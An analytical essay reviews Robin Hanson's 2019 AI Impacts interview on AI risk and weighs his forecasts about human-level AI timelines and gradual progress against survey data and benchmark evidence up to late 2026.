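# Robin Hanson's 2019 AI Impacts interview and how its claims have fared

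## What was the interview, and why did AI Impacts hold it?

On 5 September 2019, Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts interviewed the economist Robin Hanson about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. AI Impacts is a research group that studies AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability) and surveys AI researchers. It published the transcript, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, on 13 November 2019, with a recording and a bullet-point summary. The conversation was mainly about whether people should already be putting serious effort into AI safety, the work meant to keep advanced AI from causing great harm, including human extinction. Hanson thought that a small number of people should, but that the time for a large effort was still far off.

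Hanson spent about nine years in AI research before turning to economics, and by 2019 he was an associate professor at George Mason University. He is well known for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains. In the interview he gave it as an example of the futures that people neglect because AI risk takes up so much of their attention. He also drew on both careers, citing what economists have found about innovation and about agents who act for other people, and recalling from his research years that a system's overall design mattered less than AI papers suggested.

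### The Foom argument

Hanson's disagreement with the people most worried about AI goes back to 2008, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers are among the most pessimistic in the field. Yudkowsky's main argument rested on a scenario later called "Foom", in which one AI project improves itself so fast that it surpasses the rest of the world before anyone can react.

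1. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so its abilities climb very quickly.
2. The climb happens inside a single project. Nobody else has a comparable system in time to hold it in check.
3. Once the climb has begun, people can do very little to change how it ends. Any useful safety work has to come before that moment.
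4. Nobody can predict when or where the climb will begin. The work therefore has to start now.

When Hanson retold the argument to Bergal and Long, he left out self-improvement but kept the speed, the concentration in one place and the unpredictable date. Those three features are enough to make early work necessary, whatever causes them.

He also put figures on the last step. If the average expected wait is two centuries and the AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, the chance that it arrives next year is 1 in 200, or half a percent, which Hanson called "pretty high" in the AI Impacts transcript. Over a decade, the chance is about 5 percent. So even someone who expects a very long wait would have good reason to begin at once if the arrival would be sudden, and Hanson did not rest his case on long timelines alone.

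Hanson found the argument perfectly plausible given the scenario, but he put the scenario's probability well below what Yudkowsky and others in that circle believed, though above zero. He said that by 2019 more people had distanced themselves from Foom, but he had not heard as many other reasons for starting early to replace it.

### Five relative optimists

AI Impacts held the series to explore reasons for expecting advanced AI to be safe by default, meaning without special efforts by people worried about existential risk, according to its *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, called it "our AI optimism project". Optimism was uncommon among the people Bergal talked to. In a post about one of the interviews, Bergal described a 90 percent chance of safety as unusually large. When a reader asked for evidence,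 Bergal said this was an impression from conversations, mostly with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were concerned about AI risk.

Bergal, Long and their colleagues held five interviews within a month, and Hanson's was the last. They asked the interviewees much the same questions. Is it valuable for people to spend significant effort on work that aims to reduce the risk from advanced AI? How likely is a significant risk of harm without that extra effort? What evidence would change your mind? They also asked several interviewees when human-level AI (AI that can do nearly everything people can do) might arrive, and whether the methods of 2019 would lead to it.

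Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, guessed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) that there was roughly a 90 percent chance of things going well without extra safety work. This was mainly because he thought AI would develop gradually and researchers would fix faults as they appeared. His optimism depended heavily on gradual development. If an AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent or perhaps more. He also gave about a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two decades. He did not define the term, which is a near-synonym of human-level AI.

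Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what people want. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated that failing at this makes the future about 10 percent worse in expectation, and that thorough preparation might cut the loss to 5 percent. He hoped for what he called "saving throws": the problem may turn out not to exist, people may cope with it by trying, or they may decline to build AI that would destroy what they value.

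Adam Gleave, another Berkeley doctoral student, said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* that things would probably work out okay by default. He also put the chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm, without further safety efforts, at 60 to 70 percent. The interviewers had asked for the probability of a risk, which is a much weaker claim than the probability of a disaster. Gleave saw about a 10 percent chance that the problem is as hard as MIRI believes, and little reason to expect sudden jumps in AI progress.

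Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, came from outside the safety field. Long (2019) explained in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks* that the group had approached him because of his expertise in AI and his critical review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he gave a less than 1 in 100 chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within 200 years, but he thought it fairly likely that people would do serious harm with AI on purpose. He said he would be surprised if AI reached human levels of capacity "across the board" within 50 years.

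These numbers aren't directly comparable. Shah's estimate covers only AI systems that pursue their own goals against humanity, and he wrote in the comments under Bergal's post that at another time of day he might have said 80 or 95 percent. Christiano's figure is a loss of expected value and leaves out most other AI risks. Davis estimated how likely AI was to become a major problem at all, which also depends on whether it arrives.

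Hanson gave no number when Bergal asked him about harm. He worried instead that if enthusiasts kept announcing a danger that did not come, the public would not listen when a real one arrived. He said that human values have changed enormously over time, and that he could offer little assurance that our descendants, human or artificial, would keep ours. He doubted that AI was much worse in this respect than other futures. That makes him an odd fit for a series on safety by default. His optimism was mostly about timing, since he expected the danger to be distant and to become visible through concrete failures while there was still time to respond.

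### Where Hanson agreed with the others

Bergal (2020) summarised the five conversations in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* on 3 April 2020. The main finding was that all five interviewees seemed to expect AI to advance without sudden jumps, and that they were often relatively optimistic because they thought gradual development would lead people to find and fix problems along the way. Bergal's impression was that MIRI researchers, by contrast, expected fast and possibly discontinuous development, and expected developers to patch over faults and release the systems again. Bergal's notes don't fully support the claim about all five interviewees, because they include supporting material from Christiano, Shah, Gleave and Hanson but none from Davis, whose interview hardly touched on the speed of the transition.

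Bergal also noticed that little of the optimism rested on technical knowledge. Whether researchers will stop to correct a broken system is a question about institutions, and economists might be better able than safety researchers to answer whether AI advances through many small gains or a few great insights. Bergal singled out Hanson for trying to make this second question measurable.

The last takeaway was that people on different sides of the debate were not talking to each other enough. Hanson felt this strongly, telling Bergal and Long that Yudkowsky and others had stopped engaging with critics once they had funding and recognition, and that his own criticisms had "just been sitting and waiting". He complained more mildly about the interview itself, because his interviewers were reluctant to state the opposing case and left him to guess which arguments to answer. They pressed him in places,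 on field-building (recruiting and training researchers before the problem arrives) and on forecasts based on computing power. But the transcript is a poor test of Hanson's views because he mostly states them with little challenge.

Hanson's timeline for AI was a century or more. On the day the transcript appeared, Bergal (2019) remarked that this was much longer than the 50 years AI researchers gave, and suggested that the difference explained much of his disagreement with people worried about AI risk. Hanson acknowledged that researchers in surveys spoke of 40 or 50 years, loosely describing the question as when computers would be able to do "most everything". Among the interviewees, Davis had the closest timeline to Hanson's, while Shah, who gave even odds of AGI by about 2039, expected it far sooner. Bergal's explanation leaves out Hanson's confidence in gradual progress, which his argument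 depended on as much as on his timeline. By his own arithmetic, even a two-century wait would not justify delay if AI could arrive in a single leap.

### AI in September 2019

The most prominent AI achievement at the time was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hanson repeatedly cited it as an impressive result that tempts people to think human-level AI is close. Nobody in Hanson's interview mentioned GPT-2, an OpenAI model that wrote passable paragraphs and was then about seven months old. Nine days earlier, Gleave had told the same interviewers that progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, seemed to be slowing compared with 2012 and 2013. He added that OpenAI had just raised a billion dollars, and that companies with that much money and a mission to build AGI could speed it up.

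Hanson made three connected arguments in the interview. First, human-level AI is probably a century or more away. Second, AI progress is not very "lumpy", his word for progress that arrives in a few large jumps, so the world will see human-level AI coming. Third, most safety work should wait because it will be more useful later, when people have concrete systems to examine and more resources to spend on them.

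By December 2026 more than seven years of evidence bear on these arguments, though not on all of them equally. A forecast that human-level AI is a century away could fail at any time, if such AI arrived, but nobody could confirm it before 2119. Hanson's advice to wait needs a different test, because it could have been reasonable given what people knew in 2019 even if AI then moved faster than he expected. Someone could also accept his forecasts and still reject the advice. Shah came close to doing so in a newsletter that summarised four of the interviews, agreeing with almost all of Hanson's case while remarking that it was more or less an argument against the safety research Shah was doing.

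The transcript is the better authority on Hanson's views where it differs from the summary that AI Impacts placed above it. In the summary, AI Impacts wrote that Hanson thinks AI is "probably at least a century, perhaps multiple centuries away". In the conversation, Long brought up the figure, from something Hanson had written in 2012, and asked whether it was still roughly his timeline. Hanson replied by discussing averages and early surprises. He defended the reasoning when Bergal repeated the estimate later, but he never restated it as his own forecast, and the "two centuries" he mentioned was part of an illustration. It is fair to hold him to the estimate, since he had the chance to disown it and did not, but less fair to hold him to the summary's exact wording.

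## How far away did Hanson think human-level AI was, and how does that look now?

The century figure goes back to *AI Progress Estimate*, an August 2012 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably a hundred years or more away, and perhaps many centuries, if the field kept to its existing pace. Long included that condition when asking Hanson about the estimate in 2019, but AI Impacts left it out of the summary above the transcript. The condition matters because Hanson had worked out how long human-level AI would take if the pace never changed, which is not quite the same as predicting when it would arrive.

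### Twenty years divided by the share covered

In 2012 Hanson presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI and looked back over the field's last two decades. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences as true and 7.9 percent as describing something that stood out in the video. He guessed that over those twenty years, researchers in his old area had closed 5 to 10 percent of the gap to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

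If a field covers a share *s* of the distance in 20 years and keeps a steady pace, the whole distance takes 20/*s* years, of which 20 have already passed. A share of 10 percent gives 200 years in total, with 180 remaining, and a share of 5 percent gives 400 years, with 380 remaining. Hanson called this an outside view, which is a prediction based on the record of similar past cases. An inside view is based on the details of the present case.

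Hanson kept asking experts the question until 2017. He asked them to judge their field as people understood it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, and some of them appear below with the wait each implies.

| Expert and year | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at a steady pace |
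|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
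| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

A few months after the interview, Bergal ran the same calculation on a larger survey from 2016, in which machine learning researchers estimated how far their fields had come since they entered them. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median wait of 36 years from 2020 based on the 107 usable answers to that survey, compared with 372 years based on the estimates of Hanson's fifteen or so experts.

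Hanson suggested that experience explained the gap, since he had asked only people with at least 20 years in a field. He was partly right, since answers from the 2016 respondents with that much experience, of whom there were only eight, implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24. Veterans may know better how hard the remaining problems are, but they may also be averaging a recent burst of progress with many slow years before it. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said their field was speeding up.

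This method's estimates depend heavily on whether progress accelerates. Suppose a field covers 5 percent of the distance to human level in the 20 years before the survey. At a constant pace, it would need another 380 years. If its pace doubles every 20 years, it covers 10 percent in the next period, then 20, then 40, and reaches human level about 66 years after the survey. Bergal also had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median field gets there. Language was among the faster fields on Hanson's list, and the leading systems of the 2020s grew out of it, so the median field was probably the wrong one to base a forecast on.

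### Why Hanson distrusted the 50-year answers

Hanson told AI Impacts that he doubted researchers' estimate that human-level AI was 40 or 50 years away, because they gave dates about twice as far off when a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs. If computers can do everything more cheaply than people, employers should use them, so the two answers ought to be close.

Hanson explained this with construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. When people think about something abstract and far away, they tend to trust simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, someone may feel sure they will have a happy marriage one day but be unsure whether a particular relationship will survive the week. Similarly, researchers who give a date for human-level AI are thinking abstractly, while those who look back over 20 years of work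 remember the obstacles that remain. Hanson therefore trusted the answers of the second group more.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts had already noticed the mismatch. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015), she suggested, among other explanations, that hardly anyone had asked the second question, and that the small sample may have happened to come from slow fields or from researchers who were hard to impress. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that Hanson had rejected surveys that used validated techniques in favour of informal ones that better fitted his biases.

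The 2016 survey supports Grace's explanation. When asked directly how long it would take to reach an even chance of human-level machine intelligence, respondents gave a median of 40 years, or 2056. Bergal's extrapolation from their estimates of past progress also gave 2056, so the gap that Hanson wanted to explain with psychology did not appear in this larger sample.

His complaint about inconsistency has held up much better. In autumn 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median of about 23 years when asked about machines doing every task, but about 92 years, four times as long, when asked about automating every occupation. This inconsistency doesn't show which answer is wrong, but the researchers' forecasts that can be checked have often been too late. In 2022, they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

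Hanson also said his preferred method, using past experience as a guide, works only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay roughly the same. By 2026 the tools and incentives have changed greatly.

### Was it a boom like the earlier ones?

Hanson also expected a long wait because people had been this excited before. He counted booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and said the main evidence each time was impressive demonstrations. In the 1960s, people thought a machine that could play chess could do anything, because they did not realize how many other kinds of problems there were. An experienced researcher could admire AlphaGo and still list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most real-life problems.

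Hanson had made the mistake himself. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an article written some time after the interview, he recalled reading about new AI demonstrations in 1983, when he was a physics student. He concluded that machines were close to outthinking people and left for Silicon Valley to work on AI.

The comparison with earlier booms suggests that this one would fade too, but Hanson gave the interviewers no date. Bayesian Investor's *Another AI Winter?* (2019) reported that he had forecast a 20 percent fall in DeepMind's staff over the following year, but then added the correction "not exactly", so this shouldn't be counted as a failed forecast. The blogger, who partly agreed with Hanson, gave a 10 percent chance of a clear decline in AI over roughly the next five years and a 50 percent chance of an ambiguous result.

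The decline did not come. Wiblin (2026) put the industry's capital spending for the year at perhaps $600 billion in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July. A bust is still possible, since Wiblin estimates that the data centres this pays for will have to bring in about that much revenue every year to pay off. But businesses now spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, which is better evidence than a demonstration.

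Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, has proposed a way to check whether this time is different. He imagined sending the past few weeks' news back twenty years, and judged that it would have looked like the beginning of an AI Singularity, a runaway transformation by AI (quoted in September in Tabarrok 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*). He thinks the Singularity has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since there is still a dishwasher to unload. His test at least uses a standard set in advance. Hanson could reply that a researcher in 1960, sent the news that a computer had beaten the world chess champion, might have drawn the same conclusion.

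### 2150, and a bet on thirty years

Hanson gave his clearest date for human-level AI in the article with the 1983 story. The article is undated, but he treated GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as current demonstrations, which places it between 2021 and early 2023. The editors asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of AI that matches or exceeds most humans in every intellectual domain. Hanson answered roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty. He was "pretty sure" it would not come in the next thirty years and was happy to bet on that.

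Hanson expected the arrival of human-level AI to be a big event. He argued that once factories can make AI workers as well as machines, the world economy could double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He also thought brain emulations were a bit more likely than systems like GPT-3 to reach human level first.

Hanson's view had changed little in a later post, apparently from 2025. *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on Overcoming Bias, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, and that such technologies take a long time to change an economy. Hanson still thought that transformative AI would probably come eventually, though perhaps not before falling population paused innovation. A reader suggested a bet on unemployment or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade, and a reply, apparently Hanson's, offered to bet that they would not go "far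 out of the usual ranges".

In 2026 some readers of Overcoming Bias thought Hanson had changed his mind. He had written a post there against pausing AI, in which he called AIs our descendants and placed AI among the many huge changes of recent centuries. One reader commented that this was the second recent post in which he no longer seemed to think AGI was decades or centuries away. The reply was "I said nothing about timescales here." It is unsigned in the copied thread, but the wording suggests that Hanson wrote it. Another reader asked whether the next century still seemed likely for AGI, and no reply in the thread gives a date.

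Hanson has mostly been writing about topics other than AI. Only one of the twelve posts he published between 18 September and 26 October 2026 mentions AI in its title, and many of the others are about culture and morality. His forecast should therefore still be judged by the 2150 date.

### What the evidence of 2026 says about the distance

AI has advanced most where answers are easy to check. Wiblin's main pieces of evidence from the year included an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In the passage Tabarrok quoted, Aaronson did not expect to be needed to prove a theorem ever again.

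Progress in software is similar. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Wiblin reported in July that this length had been doubling every four months, and that the best models often completed work that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. But the tasks are cleanly specified, the people in the comparison are new to the code, and succeeding half the time is not very reliable. By METR's rule of thumb, a model that succeeds at 50 percent of a group of tasks always completes about a third of them and never completes another third. Coding is also only part of the work at an AI company.

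These successes don't rule out Hanson's point about simplifying assumptions, because proofs and programs can both be checked. Messier work is a better test of his view, and Wiblin found that models still struggled with it. The evidence comes from odd experiments in which models run simulated vending machines, put on live events as a group, or manage a real shop and cafe, where they have to handle employees, deliveries and official forms. Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. While that gap lasts, these systems fall short of doing nearly everything people can do.

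Most forecasters now expect human-level AI long before 2150. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, puts the current range of debate at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates favoured mainly by people who expect today's methods to fail. It also examines why a prominent 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. That forecast and its successor assumed that the effective computing power available for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With the corrected numbers, the successor model gives 2030. Hanson's method had the same weakness in a more extreme form because it allowed for no acceleration.

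Not everyone expects AGI so soon. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives a median of 2050 from the LEAP panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Under the panel's demanding definition, a commercially available system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date is for when most panellists will agree that such a system exists, if that happens before 2100. The economist John Quiggin is more doubtful. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always 20 years away, and reprinted a 2005 book review to show how old today's claims are.

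Like Hanson, superforecasters expected a long wait. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a 2022 tournament they gave only a 13 percent chance that, by 2070, cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as deeply. Nobody had tested superforecasters over such a long period, so it is unclear how much weight the figure deserves. Forecasts over much shorter periods have since gone wrong. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin, who recounted the episode, had been just as surprised.

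FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters, found that several moved their AGI dates later during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs sooner. If the LEAP median of about 2050 is right, Hanson's thirty-year bet has close to even odds, though he offered it as a safe one.

Hanson's century estimate remains open, but we can now judge his statement to AI Impacts that "we know we're not close". He had contrasted being five years away with being perhaps halfway. If "close" meant within five years, he was right, because human-level AI had not arrived by September 2024, five years after the interview. But he was wrong about how well anyone knew the distance. At 5 to 10 percent every 20 years, a field would have covered only about 2 to 4 percent of the distance to human-level AI between 2019 and 2026. In that time, language models went from writing passable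 paragraphs to completing a day's programming and disproving a central conjecture in geometry. Their trouble with messy work still counts against calling AI human-level today, but nobody can say in 2026 that we *know* human-level AI isn't close.

### Automation and pay

Hanson preferred to track AI's effect on jobs. He and Keller Scholl had been studying O*NET, a US database in which people rate how automated about 800 kinds of job are, from one to five. Twenty-five mundane features of a job predicted half the variation in those ratings, and that relationship had hardly changed in 20 years. When jobs became more automated, the number of workers and their wages barely changed. Hanson told AI Impacts that if someone kept tracking these data, ideally separating AI from other machinery, a break in the pattern might show that AI had begun to matter.

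The fair way to apply Hanson's test would be to repeat the same analysis. Economic growth is a rougher substitute. In the Overcoming Bias thread that contains the offer to bet, someone, possibly Hanson, wrote in an unsigned reply that growth was no higher on average, so he doubted innovation had sped up overall. A reader objected that growth is a noisy measure, because AI might be keeping the economy on trend when it would otherwise shrink.

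Another reader in the thread felt that AI was improving at least five times as fast as internet technology had in the 1990s. The reply, again unsigned, was that personal experience of AI is the wrong measure, and that using AI to change big parts of the economy would count for more.

In the article with the 2150 estimate, Hanson proposed a simpler measure, the share of the world's pay that goes to AI. He said this share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. It is still low. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of 2026, little more than 1 percent of the roughly $15 trillion that American employees earn. But the share is no longer rising slowly, since the two companies' revenue had been growing at an annualised rate of 700 percent over the previous six months.

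Steady economic growth doesn't show that human-level AI is far off. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that US growth stayed near 2 percent a year while computers, the internet and other general-purpose technologies profoundly changed how people live. We would therefore expect to see ordinary growth whether human-level AI were a century away or ten years away with firms slow to adopt it. By Hanson's own account, growth explodes only after AI can replace workers cheaply, so his economic measures may give little warning beforehand.

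## Has AI progress come in many small steps?

Hanson's case that AI progress is not very lumpy rested mostly on evidence from outside AI. He expected even the largest jumps to add only a little to total progress.

Hanson told AI Impacts that citations were among the best measures of how lumpy progress is. In every academic field, most papers receive few citations, and the famous ones together receive a fairly small share of the total. He said studies of innovation show a similar pattern, and he recalled a graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest improvements in speed or energy efficiency made up only a small part of the overall rise. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work, which spreads their benefits over time.

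Hanson had made the citation argument in a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias. It drew on a review in *Science* that divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year. After that adjustment, citations followed the same distribution in most disciplines. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning advanced in unusually large lumps, its citations should be unusually unequal, and he doubted that they were.

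A few days later Hanson added the caveat that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. The best paper of the year would then get the same share of citations whether it was a small improvement or a revolution. He thought this unlikely, but it would explain why the curve hardly varies between fields. A reader of Overcoming Bias offered another explanation, that nearly all citations come from universities, while companies and armies keep their most valuable research secret.

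The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a stronger objection in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019). Mathematicians had failed to prove the Poincaré conjecture for about a century when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on ideas from the 1980s, so the progress looks gradual in hindsight, but beforehand nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained. Mathematics has the same spread of citations as other fields, so that spread can't rule out a sudden result from a private project. Even if Hanson was right that progress comes in small steps, people may not be able to tell how many are left.

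### How lumpiness changes the odds

Lumpiness affects the chance that human-level AI arrives surprisingly early. Hanson's illustration assumed an average wait of 200 years and a single all-or-nothing jump, which gives a 0.5 percent chance each year. The chance of the jump happening within seven years of the interview would then be 1 − 0.995^7, or about 3.4 percent.

Now suppose that getting there takes several jumps in sequence, still averaging 200 years in total. With two jumps of 100 years each on average, the chance of finishing within seven years falls to about 0.23 percent. With four jumps averaging 50 years each, it is about 1 in 70,000. With a hundred jumps averaging two years each, the total is typically within about 20 years of the average, which fits Hanson's remark that a process with little lumpiness takes "10% less or 10% more" time than expected.

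This is reassuring only if the average is right. If the average were 20 years, a hundred small steps would bring human-level AI in about 18 to 22 years, just as reliably. Hanson partly accepted this point, telling AI Impacts that the date would still be more or less random to someone with no idea how much progress is required.

### Intelligence as a large set of tools

Hanson thought that intelligence was made of many small pieces. He said that most of the value in what people learn at school or work lies in many specific tools, and little in the most general ones. If a typical innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will be small because most tools are small. Anyone who expects a giant breakthrough must think that intelligence has perhaps ten big pieces to find instead of 100,000 little ones. Hanson suspected that academics were drawn to this idea because they admire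 elegant theories and brilliant people such as the mathematician John von Neumann.

Hanson compared the brain to a computer program with 100,000 lines of code, 100 of which account for 90 percent of the running time. Because the brain does many things in parallel, those 100 lines would fill about 90 percent of its volume. Scientists could understand nearly all the tissue and still know only a thousandth of the program. The rest of the code would handle rare but important situations.

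Humans look like a counterexample, since they came to dominate the planet quickly. Hanson answered that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, but that humans are modestly better at watching others, copying them and controlling fine movements and sounds. Together, he argued, these improvements were enough for cultural evolution, in which each generation adds to the skills of the last.

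A commenter under the transcript used this example against Hanson, arguing that if small changes to a primate brain led to human dominance, small changes to an AI system might also have huge effects. Hanson's argument makes it less likely that an outsider will build human-level AI with a radically new design. It does not rule out a leading lab crossing a similar threshold without realising it as it gradually improves its system. This is a gap in his argument, because he described human evolution as passing a threshold.

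His other biological example was the cockroach. Computers had long exceeded cockroaches in raw computing power, and had passed mice too, but no machine could do everything either animal does. Long mentioned that Christiano thought AI might be at roughly insect level. Hanson wanted to see an artificial insect survive in a complicated simulated world with predators and parasites, and would not be much impressed by a robot that did a bee's dance.

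Hanson's years in research led him to believe that good results came mostly from hard work on the details, and less from a system's architecture (its overall design). He suggested testing this by building systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, then measuring how much each mattered. A 10 percent gain from better architecture would fit his view. A 10- or 100-fold gain would change his mind, because one group could then suddenly leave everyone else behind.

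### Has measured progress been smooth?

The best broad measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Individual benchmarks usually become too easy within one to three years, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Models of the older kind had improved by only 6 points a year.

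The change came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, beating the previous record of 130. At the old rate, that gain would have taken just over a year. Three months later, o1 reached 142.7. GPT-4 may have been a jump of similar size. It scored 126 in March 2023, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113 that June, though the early scores are uncertain by several points.

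Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying any human games, as evidence that progress was lumpy. Hanson replied in the 2018 post that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, but that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. The jumps with GPT-4 and the first reasoning models come close to being two big lumps in a row. But between and after them, the record has risen in much smaller steps.

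Progress in November 2026 was fast but not clearly off the trend. Extending Epoch AI's trend line to 12 November gives a score of 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, raised the record to 174, a figure Globaia also reports from Epoch's data. That score is about five months ahead of the line but just inside the interval. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it later that month.

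A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in particular abilities. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved under 10 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in early 2026. Fable 5, which came out in June, solved 88 percent. The two models are only about 12.5 points apart on Epoch's index, less than a year of progress at the recent rate. Someone following the index's steady rise could still have failed to predict when AI would become useful for research mathematics.

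AI has also improved quickly at messy work, though from a low level. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete entire freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. AI still failed at most projects, as Hanson's view that there are many small difficulties would suggest. But Fable 5 scored almost double the 8.3 percent of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than two weeks before Fable 5.

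### Has one project pulled far ahead?

Hanson thought that progress would be spread across many AI systems rather than concentrated in one. The evidence so far supports him. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year, longer than any model since. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Globaia counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record has passed from one lab to another.

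The table shows eight developers' best scores in Epoch's September data. The last column converts each gap into time at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Under 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
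| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta AI | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |

The margin of error on most of these scores is two or three points, so the order of neighbouring developers means little. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China, and the three Chinese developers in the table were four to six months behind. Competitors quickly matched even the jump to reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights were published in January 2025, scored higher than the reasoning models OpenAI had released four months earlier.

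The index covers models that outsiders can test, so it could miss a lead inside a company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model absent from Epoch's table, could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Selected partners were already using it before any public release. According to Against Moloch's *AI Radar #31*, Epoch found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of past trends at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. A seven-month lead in a dangerous skill is large, but it is far from Foom.

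### Did general methods beat special tools?

Hanson's claims have fared worst on this question. He told AI Impacts that optimism about machine learning depended on whether existing systems could do basically everything given enough data and computing power, and he doubted that they could. Since then, general-purpose language models have replaced specially designed systems at one task after another.

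Gwern described this change in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in 2022, after rereading old papers. Many presented elaborate systems of a dozen components that achieved a small gain and that nobody used again. Researchers had also put great effort into automated searches for better architectures, when enlarging a standard model would have worked better. Gwern credited most of the progress to hardware and to better use of it.

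Hanson had responded to an early form of this argument in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019). He quoted Shah's view that a system trained as a whole usually beats one that people have divided into parts, and replied that even the best machine learning systems had a lot of structure and that systems of much larger scope would need a lot more.

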